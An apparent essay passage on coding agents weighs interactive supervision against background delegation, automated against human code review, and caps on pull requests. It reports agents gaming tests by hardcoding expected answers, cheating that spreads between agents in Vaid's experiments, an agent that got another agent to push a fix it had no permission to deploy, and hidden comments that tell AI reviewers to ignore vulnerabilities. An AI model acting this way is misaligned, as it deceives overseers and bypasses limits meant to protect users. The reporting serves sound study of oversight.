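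*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports similar behaviour in operations work, such as running and configuring live systems. When given harmless but incomplete instructions, agents consistently acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended. Mistakes in this kind of work can take effect immediately, and closing a pull request does not undo them.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on what it has been told about the user. In a tool-use test, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in a live session and ready to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts each, the agent asked the attentive user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The answers raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the busy one. The extra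 questions helped, but the average question added less, so a user who is present gets better results partly by putting up with less useful interruptions.

### Early answers and late ones

A reviewer can also supply a missing detail by commenting on the finished pull request. The case for staying with the agent therefore depends on how much less useful that detail is once the agent has finished.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by giving agents missing information at fixed points in a run. In coding tasks where the agent lacked part of the goal, the success rate (again counting the best of three attempts) was 86% if the information came a tenth of the way through, 71% if it came nine-tenths of the way through, and 46% if it never came. When the agent lacked details about which data or files to use, the rates were 100%, 75% and 63% respectively.

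Late answers helped much less in short tasks that involved choosing the right tools. Clarifying the goal early gave a 78% success rate, but by 70% of the way through the task, clarifying it was no better than saying nothing. The coding results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that answers after the midpoint leave an agent worse off than never asking. Late answers probably help more in coding because an agent can rewrite code, whereas in a short chain of tool calls it may have too few steps left to start again.

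These results support the claim that early correction is best, but they also support final review, since most of the benefit in coding remained after a long delay. The samples were small (18 coding tasks and three models), and the rates didn't fall steadily between the early and late points. The researchers also didn't count the reviewer's time. By the end of a coding run, the agent had taken about ten actions that it wouldn't have needed with full information, and a reviewer may have to read the results of those actions before finding the mistake.

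The agents timed their own questions poorly. In a separate set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. A person watching the agent work can step in before it asks.

### Learning the code by following the work

A programmer who has followed each of the agent's decisions should find the final review easier, because much of the code will be familiar. The closest experiment only partly supports this.

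In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an interactive agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an older model. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code without seeing it in full, then extended the game without the agent.

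The agent group built the first version faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but understood it much less well. The agent group did at most slightly better on the extension, and did worse after the researchers accounted for its better starting code.

The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. How they accepted edits seemed to matter, but the file-by-file group had also scored higher on an earlier quiz about web programming, and with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Even the file-by-file group understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

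Everyone in this experiment was present while the AI worked, so the experiment can't show how a background run would have affected their understanding. It does show that being present isn't enough to ensure understanding. People seem to learn more by writing code than by reading it, and someone who presses "accept all" in the editor may learn no more than someone who returns to a finished pull request.

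### Comparing the two ways of working

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing supervision with delegation. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot solved programming problems with it and with OpenHands, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Copilot suggested code that the students had to run and fix themselves, while OpenHands could do the whole job from a description.

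The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their attention with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot, although the total time, including the agent's working time, was similar. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. One student, surprised by ten files with more than 1,000 lines each, asked the agent whether the code could have been simpler.

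This is a good result for delegation, and it came from a model that is now well out of date. But the students corrected OpenHands in a chat window as they went, so both conditions were interactive. The study compared doing much of the work oneself with directing an agent, and didn't test leaving an agent to work alone.

Supervision can also take more time than people realise. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* summarises an early 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which developers using Cursor interactively took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Better models may have changed the result since then, but a programmer's impression is evidently a poor guide to whether staying with the agent is worth it.

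In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used data up to November 2025 to track public repositories before and after their first pull request from a coding agent, and compared them with similar repositories that had not adopted agents. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use in the editor, commits rose by 36%. In 117 projects that already used AI in the editor, the estimated rise was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Code complexity rose in both groups.

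The study measured what happened when projects added agents, with or without earlier editor tools, though the paper's title suggests a contest between the two modes. The projects that already used AI were also larger and busier, and may have been slower to merge anything. The agents' pull requests included those from Claude Code, which mix interactive and background use. The findings suggest that adding agents is unlikely to greatly increase the output of a team already working closely with AI, but they don't show which mode works better for a given task.

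### When delegation saves attention

Suppose a programmer spends 30 minutes supervising an agent through a task. Delegating the task instead would take five minutes to write the instructions and 15 to review the result. If every run succeeded, delegation would save ten minutes.

Now suppose that a share *q* of runs fails, and the programmer rewrites the instructions and reviews a new run each time. The first run takes 20 minutes of the programmer's attention, a second is needed with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The average total is 20 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + …), or 20/(1 − *q*) minutes, which reaches 30 when *q* is one-third. With these numbers, delegation saves attention only if more than two-thirds of runs succeed.

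With full instructions, the AM-Bench agents passed that mark, succeeding 76.5% of the time. At that rate, delegation would take about 26 minutes, compared with 80 minutes at the 25% success rate they had with an ambiguous goal. Spending a few more minutes on the instructions could therefore matter more than the choice of model.

The break-even success rate is the time a person spends on one delegated run divided by the time supervision would take, so it is lower for tasks that take longer than 30 minutes to supervise. If supervision took an hour and writing and review still took 20 minutes, delegation would save time at any success rate above one-third. If review time grew with the task, the advantage would shrink.

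The example leaves out several things, most seriously failures that nobody notices. Suppose a third of runs fail and the reviewer catches only half of the failures. The programmer then repeats fewer runs, and the average time spent drops from 30 minutes to 24. A team that measures only time could mistake this careless review for efficiency, even though one in five of the accepted changes is faulty.

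The example also assumes that supervised work always succeeds and that each new run has the same chance as the last. An agent that failed because of a missing detail will probably keep failing until someone supplies it. Some failures are also obvious within a minute, so they take less time to review than a full review would.

However, the sum counts every minute of attention equally. Someone who delegates can do other work while the agent runs and choose when to review the result. That may be worth a few extra minutes in total, especially to someone whose day would otherwise be broken up by short waits. But switching between several half-finished tasks also takes effort, which few of the studies of success rates measure.

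### Plans, questions and phones

Many products now offer something between constant supervision and a single check at the end. GitHub's cloud agent, for example, offers plan approval. In the postcode case, the plan might include saving postcodes exactly as customers type them, and the programmer could object before the agent had written any code.

Claude Code users often reject such plans, so they seem to read them. Pu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that planning also helps the agent notice what it doesn't know. They compared four ways of organising an agent's work, using GPT-5.2 on office tasks. The version that planned first asked the most questions, and it was among the best on tasks that were impossible without a missing detail. But the simplest version had the highest success rate overall, and no person approved the plans.

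A plan also can't settle questions that haven't come up yet. When Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on database queries, it asked about 61% of the gaps in its tasks when it could explore the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A coding agent can usually read the project before it plans, so it should do better than 11%, but it may still miss problems that appear only when it runs the code.

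For those, the agent has to be able to ask questions during the run. Claude Code has a tool for this, but the agent won't necessarily use it well. In the AM-Bench runs with incomplete instructions, agents asked in about 27% of cases in one harness and 9–11% in the other three, so toolmakers can influence how often their agents ask. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks as a result.

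Methods for deciding when a question is worth interrupting the user are less developed. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared public material on five coding agents, including the background agents from Cursor and GitHub. It found no documentation that any of them meaningfully considered how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

A phone could make such questions easier to answer, because the user wouldn't have to return to their desk. Gulati and colleagues' coding results suggest that a short delay would do little harm if the agent kept working. Success was 86% when the goal was clarified 10% of the way through the task, and 81% when it was clarified at 30%. This is an inference, because the study used simulated answers and didn't test people on phones. A programmer can decide from a phone whether to keep the space in a postcode, but should probably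 wait for a larger screen to review the code, since Willison had trouble judging Jules's work on his phone.

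## The case for letting automated checks replace human reading

Some researchers and engineering teams now argue that people shouldn't need to read agents' code, at least for most changes, which would largely remove Willison's problem of reviewing it on a phone. They would check the work with tests, automated reviewers and monitoring, while people spent their time deciding what the software should do. This approach suits background agents best because nobody has to be present. Most of the evidence comes from unattended agents or from agents' pull requests, although companies' own figures often include interactive work.

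### Monperrus's argument against mandatory review

Monperrus, a researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes the fullest case in *The End of Code Review*. He begins by noting that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and that authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. He argues that review also protects teams less than they think, citing studies at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and seldom caught deep logical errors.

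An agent can look for defects with the whole file, the tests and each function's history available. It can also enforce a team's conventions and explain the change to colleagues in writing. Monperrus concludes that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. He concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which people learn from each other, and suggests pair programming, design discussions and mentoring to make up for it.

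He is most critical of the arrangement many companies have now, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors, which are hard to spot in a diff. The reviewer approves the code because it seems plausible and the tests pass. As agents produce more, the review queue grows and people rush more. He thinks the company ends up with slower releases and very little extra safety.

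The complaint about queues has some support. In a LeadDev survey described in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More of them thought reviews had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than thought reviews had sped up (25%). LeadDev, a publisher, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review and benefits if people believe human review is too slow, sponsored the survey.

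At the largest scale, it is hard for people to read every code change. Anthropic (2026) reported merging around 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak, since the chart Willison (2026) reproduces in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* shows a high of 30,401 on 9 September and about 17,000 a day shortly before. Even at five minutes each, reading 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people.

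The evidence that agents review better than people is much weaker. Monperrus relies mainly on agents' success at fixing real GitHub issues, which shows that they can write code, and on older studies of automatically generated review comments. He acknowledges that until someone compares agents and people on known defects, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". His claim that human review of routine changes is already not worth the effort therefore goes beyond his evidence.

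### Teams that merge without a human reader

StrongDM, a security software company, has the strictest published rule, under which members of one team may neither write nor review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the team, which McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started with two colleagues in July 2025. He thought this might work because, with a version of Claude from late 2024, long agent runs had begun to improve the code instead of accumulating errors.

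McCarthy also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days. The money pays for writing and testing as well as checking, but doing without human readers may not be cheap. He gives no figures for defects or outages, so his account is useful for seeing how such a team works but not for judging its software.

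OpenAI has tried a less strict version. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced roughly a million lines of code. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it in response to their comments until they approve it. It often merges the result too, which GitHub's agent can't do. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

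The team lets very few checks block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can inspect, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. Under this policy, Codex at first copied bad patterns already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had background agents look for violations and submit small repairs.

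The product has hundreds of users, but most are OpenAI's own staff, who can probably tolerate a bad release more easily than a bank's customers could. Lopopolo doesn't know how coherent the design will stay over several years, and he warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools.

Anthropic has removed human review more gradually. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said that an engineer responsible for the area must still approve changes to the core of Claude Code, but an automated reviewer increasingly handles the entire review for the outer layers. Much of this is background work, since 65% of the team's product pull requests are landed by Claude Tag, an agent that can start on a bug report without anyone prompting it.

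Wu said it took more than six months to get this far. People reviewed everything at first, and the team then dropped that requirement for files where the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of examples used to test later versions of the reviewer. This is a sensible way to build trust, but the 100% can only refer to issues that somebody found. If a person and the automated reviewer both miss a fault, nobody counts it until it causes trouble.

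### What takes the reader's place

The replacement checks start with a written specification. For the web shop's postcode fix, someone writes down that the checkout page must accept postcodes with or without a space, reject empty ones, and remove any space before saving, because the delivery company's system can't handle spaces. The agent needs all of this in a form it can read. Lopopolo's team keeps its plans and design decisions in the repository, because Codex can't use what people agreed in a chat thread or never wrote down.

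The team then needs tests that the agent can't tamper with. McCarthy found that his team's agent took shortcuts to pass narrow tests, for example by writing code that returned "true" whatever the input. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test is in the same codebase. McCarthy's team therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. He compares them to a holdout set, the examples that machine learning researchers keep out of training to test whether a model generalizes.

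A language model judges the results, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

If 970 of 1,000 simulated checkouts work, satisfaction is 97%. That figure is the same whether the 30 failures are harmless or affect every customer in one region, so someone still has to decide which failures are acceptable.

Many faults appear only when a program uses another company's service. StrongDM built working imitations of six services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' limits. If a delivery company's system rejects postcodes with spaces, an imitation of it could reveal that a shop was sending them, but only if whoever built the imitation had included that rule.

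A simple automated reviewer gives a language model the diff and some surrounding code, asks it to look for problems, and posts its answers as comments. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes how several agents examine each pull request at the company. Each agent looks for one narrow kind of problem, can consult records of past incidents, and must write a proof that any problem it reports is real. Conventional security scanners run alongside the agents. As Anthropic gained confidence in the agents' findings, the share of pull requests on which they left a substantive comment rose from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't necessarily mean that they missed fewer problems.

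After the merge, the team can release the change in stages. The shop might show the new checkout page to 1% of its customers a day before the rest. The Claude Code team releases features to Anthropic's own staff first. Meanwhile, monitoring software checks for problems, such as a jump in failed deliveries. When an alert goes off at Anthropic, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes drafts a fix, which it isn't allowed to deploy.

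If the change turns out to be bad, the team can roll back to the previous version. This removes the bad code, as deleting a branch would, but it doesn't undo what the code has already done. The shop would still have wrongly formatted postcodes in its database, and some parcels would already have gone astray. The argument that mistakes are easy to correct is therefore much stronger for a misplaced button than for a change to stored data or payments.

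### Where people still decide

All the supporters of automated checks except McCarthy keep people involved in some changes. Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk work, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person has to answer, and would also have people step in when agents report that they are unsure. Lopopolo's engineers choose what to build, turn users' complaints into requirements and check that the finished product does what they wanted. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. But he would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, permissions or database structure.

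A response to Lopopolo's post, also titled *Harness Engineering* and published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests the more modest aim of directing human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminating it. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) likewise want reviewers to supervise specialised agents while keeping the key decisions themselves.

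This depends on sorting changes by risk, which people find difficult. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. A one-line edit that would be trivial on a help page can be disastrous in the code that controls who can see a customer's address.

Anthropic partly guards against bad sorting by having people inspect a sample of the automated approvals, drawn more heavily from riskier code. New automated reviewers begin in "shadow mode", where they can comment but a person still approves changes, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Sampling is good for estimating how often a reviewer fails, but it stops few individual failures. If people inspected a random 5% of approvals, they would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 faulty changes (1 − 0.95²⁰), and on average 19 of the 20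 would go through unread.

Clinton also describes an incident that followed a model upgrade. The agent that investigates alerts messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to push a fix, which the first agent had no permission to do itself. A human review step that was still in place caught the change. Clinton concluded that a team has to limit what an agent can reach through other agents as well as what it can do alone.

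It is less clear who should answer for a fault if nobody read the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for it. LeadDev asked respondents who they would hold accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48%, and whoever approved it by 14%. Monperrus replies that companies already let automated scanners block a release without naming a person behind each verdict. That is true, but a scanner that blocks a release usually just delays it, whereas an automated reviewer that wrongly approves one can harm somebody.

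### How automated reviewers perform

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) offers what looks like the most direct evidence against automated review. It covers 3,109 agent-written pull requests with review comments in public GitHub projects. Most of these were background work, although some may have come from interactive sessions. The main comparison covers a smaller group in which reviewers had commented without formally approving or requesting changes.

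| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that automated reviewers can't effectively replace people. Maintainers choose which pull requests to spend time on, while an automated reviewer typically comments on whatever arrives. People are more likely to comment on changes the project wants, so the pull requests with only automated comments probably include many that nobody cared about.

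That alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose teams merge 80% of the changes they want and 32% of the others, and that comments have no effect on what gets merged. If teams want three-quarters of the pull requests with human comments, 68% of that group will merge (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 32). If they want only a quarter of those with automated comments, 44% will merge. These shares are invented, but they nearly reproduce the real figures even though neither kind of reviewer is better in this example.

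The automated reviewers in this dataset never approved a pull request alone and never formally requested changes, so people or their merge settings decided the outcome. Some of the tools were security scanners, which have a much narrower job than general review. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, because a good reviewer should keep faulty code out.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at the 98 pull requests that had only automated comments and closed without merging. In 60% of them, keywords suggested that fewer than a third of the comments concerned an important problem. They take this as a sign that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but caution that correlation isn't causation. They also didn't measure the comments on the pull requests that merged, which may have been just as noisy.

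A larger study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. Human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. This supports Monperrus's complaint that agents add to reviewers' work, but only slightly. Agents often reply when a person comments, which lengthens the conversation whether or not the code is worse.

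Conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after 30.6% fewer rounds than those in which people reviewed each other's code. They may have been shorter because the comments were clearer, or because developers ignored them. The second explanation is plausible, since an earlier analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite found that developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9–19.2% of those from automated reviewers. The tools may have improved since then.

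None of these studies measured what share of a known set of faults a reviewer found. Anthropic comes closer, with Clinton reporting that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. These bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average, and catching a third of them is a real improvement. But the figure measures what automated reviewers can add to an existing process, and is weak evidence of what would happen if people stopped reading. Estimating that would require a count of the faults that people catch and the agents miss.

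Anthropic's assessment of its automated checks may also be too favourable. The Claude Code team updates its automated reviewer to catch the mistakes behind earlier incidents. If Anthropic assessed the checks on those same incidents, new bugs would be a harder test.

AI may help less with serious faults than with minor ones. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no more serious ones. The study was about people working with AI, so it doesn't show how well a team of separate automated reviewers would do, but it shows why counting their comments is a poor way to judge them.

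### When writer and reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose the agent working on the postcode bug wrongly assumes that the shop should save the space, and writes both the code and a test on that assumption. A second copy of the same model reviews the change, accepts the same assumption and sees the test pass. The code now has three apparent confirmations, all based on the same mistake.

The effect of such overlap is easy to calculate. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

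*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (*m* = 20%), two independent reviewers (*ρ* = 0) would together miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 12%, and if they always missed the same faults they would miss 20%, so the second reviewer would catch nothing extra. Correlated failures can also occur between a writer and a reviewer. The faults left in finished code are those the writer didn't notice, and a reviewer with the same weaknesses is likely to be worst at finding them.

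In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. The question doesn't distinguish between a fresh copy of the same model and a different model, or between interactive and background work. However, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags. Verifying those flags protects a team from false alarms, but not from faults the tool missed.

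It is still uncertain how strongly the errors of current models coincide. Monperrus lists this as an open research question and calls for experiments that vary both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it. Recent experiments partly answer the question for one conspicuous kind of fault, cheating on tests.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write special code for particular inputs, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the bad test, or it could cheat, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. The 17 experiments involved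 20,111 agents working without human supervision, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check had labelled the cheats "accepted" because they passed the visible tests.

Agents cheated more often when they were told how acceptance worked, even without an example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such statement. This result is a concern for any team that tells its agents exactly which visible checks they have to pass.

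Vaid then had a gpt-5.6-luna agent review the submissions, many of which came from agents running the same model. It approved only one of 172 cheats. This counts against the strongest form of the worry about shared blind spots, because a model that often cheats can still recognise cheating in code it reviews. But special code for a particular test input is fairly easy to spot, and a reasonable but wrong assumption about postcodes could be much harder because nothing in the code looks deceptive.

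Rejecting the cheats didn't keep the other agents honest either. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat after the review, nearly always with a "rejected" label, 59 also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before anyone accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when it had already been accepted.

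In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated. In a smaller experiment within one conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

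A shared codebase is also a record of work that a person or an automated check has accepted. Lopopolo observed that Codex copies bad patterns, which suggests that something similar can happen in practice, though he was describing poor style, not cheating. Real projects seldom contain a test that no honest solution can pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how quickly a shortcut could spread once an automated check has accepted it, but not how often that happens in ordinary software.

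### Different models, tests and tools

Supporters of automated review reply that its checks don't all have to come from the same source. Monperrus recommends using several independent reviewers, possibly on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change merges. Clinton believes that Anthropic's narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, partly because each has its own task and its own context (the material the model works from). He gives no measurements of how much their errors overlap. Separate contexts prevent one agent from accepting another's reasoning, but agents built on the same model may still make the same wrong assumption.

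Vaid's experiments offer some support for mixing models. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated. A team using both would have at least one model that reliably objected. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Teams would therefore have to test particular combinations on their own kind of work.

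Running the code gives a more independent check than asking another model's opinion, because a program either handles a postcode or fails. The check is only as good as its expected answers, as Vaid's faulty tests show. Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it passes tests the agent can't see. StrongDM's scenarios use the same idea. This wasn't tested in any of the 17 experiments, but it should work against the kinds of cheating found in them. Writing code to give the wrong answer for one visible input would not help an agent pass a hidden test that had the right answer.

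Manipulation is harder to deal with. An attacker could hide instructions in a code comment telling an AI reviewer to ignore a vulnerability. Monperrus accepts that no defence fully solves this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness. Several models may be harder to fool than one, but they could all follow the same hidden instructions.

More models and tools also can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the specification omits the delivery company's rule about spaces, the agent may write incorrect code that passes the hidden tests and every automated review. A human reviewer could easily miss the error too, but one who had dealt with last year's failed deliveries might remember the rule. A team that stops reading changes therefore has to collect that kind of knowledge from people before the agent starts, or rely on monitoring to reveal what it missed.

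## The case for limiting output to what people can review

An agent can finish the postcode fix and nine other changes in a morning, but the colleague who reviews them reads no faster than before. Supporters of automated review would mostly stop relying on that colleague. Others would keep the human reviewer and limit agents' output to what a team's reviewers have time to read properly.

Most of the evidence on this view mixes background and interactive use of agents. People who receive a pull request often can't tell how closely anyone watched the agent that wrote it, so the limits usually cover both kinds of use, and sometimes human-written code.

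### Ronacher's growing queue

The programmer Armin Ronacher argues for limiting output to what people can review in his February 2026 essay *The Final Bottleneck*. He points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams that did both felt no need to program more slowly. Now changes can arrive faster than people can read them, and making room for a larger backlog doesn't stop it from growing. When he wrote the essay, the open-source AI project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests.

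Suppose a project receives 40 pull requests a week, and its maintainers have 15 hours a week for review. At half an hour each, they can review 30, so the backlog grows by ten a week. After a year, 520 are waiting, and a new pull request will wait more than 17 weeks for review. By then it may be too out of date to merge, and its author may have lost interest. Another two and a half hours of review a week would only halve the backlog's growth.

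One remedy is to restrict incoming pull requests. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, a project whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they don't already trust and sometimes take a "vacation" from open-source work.

He also considers the alternative, which he calls giving in. Customers' complaints would go straight to agents, other agents would review the fixes, and people would rubber-stamp the results in the morning. He compares this to the textile mills, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the individual weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the cloth. He finds the prospect unappealing but admits that he doesn't know what would make it work, so he expresses doubt more than he proposes a plan.

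### Someone has to answer for the change

Ronacher's main objection to giving in is that a machine can't take responsibility. He says that as long as he has to answer for the code, he is the bottleneck, as he was before agents.

This argument doesn't quite show that somebody must read every change, because managers answer for work they haven't read. It also needs the claim that people can't reasonably answer for code they don't understand. That claim is more convincing for a payment system than for a page that a team can replace in an afternoon.

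OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, takes a strict position in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It says every AI-generated change should have a human owner, and a developer who has reviewed and understood the change should approve it before it merges. It also says reviewers should look at every file and that an AI's approval is no substitute for a person's. The advice isn't binding, but a team that followed it couldn't adopt StrongDM's ban on human review or let GitHub's automated reviewer supply the only approval.

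In August 2026, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, chose among eight policies on AI contributions, including a ban. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winning text beat the ban by 287 votes to 115. Under the new policy, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI, but expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit. Anyone planning large-scale or automated changes should discuss them with the project first, and a person must oversee any automated process and answer for what it produces.

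*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests. Debian's text is narrower, because it puts the duty on the submitter and doesn't require a second reader. It also leaves disclosure of AI use voluntary. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that someone reading a change still can't tell whether a model wrote it.

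### How open-source projects limit submissions

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) recounts that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were short of review time before agents existed. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz and colleagues (2026) estimated that 294 repositories together received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected without AI adoption. That averages fewer than two per repository, so the large number of pull requests at a project like OpenClaw isn't typical. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that merged was also 18% lower than expected, either because the work was worse or because maintainers had less patience with strangers.

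Few projects have responded with a ban. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 AI policies from popular repositories and well-known organisations. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Most popular projects may have no policy at all. The researchers found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories they searched, though they looked for particular file names and keywords and could have missed some.

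Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions. Nearly half (48.4%) were rules for closing pull requests aggressively, and 20.8% were for banning or blocking users. Bans on fully autonomous agents, the measure aimed most directly at background agents, made up 13.8%.

Some projects restrict outside code regardless of how it was written. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes several whose maintainers use agents heavily themselves. OpenAI accepts outside code for Codex by invitation only. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts bug reports and test results from the public but not pull requests. Newcomers to Ghostty, a terminal program, can submit code freely once a maintainer has vouched for them.

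These maintainers have concluded that directing their own agent takes less effort than evaluating a stranger's code. They already know what they asked the agent to do, which is the advantage Willison has when he reviews work he specified. But their rules limit only what outsiders send. A maintainer with five agents can still produce more code than anyone on the project reads, so the rules protect review time without necessarily limiting output to what people can review.

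### GitHub's controls on intake

GitHub now provides settings for much of this. In February, it added settings that let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set the cap for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

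Someone who reaches the cap on open pull requests has to close one or have one merged before opening another. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's cap, drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Once people reach the cap, they can submit work only as fast as the project deals with it, which encourages them to send their best work first. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said the cap had helped his team want to review pull requests again.

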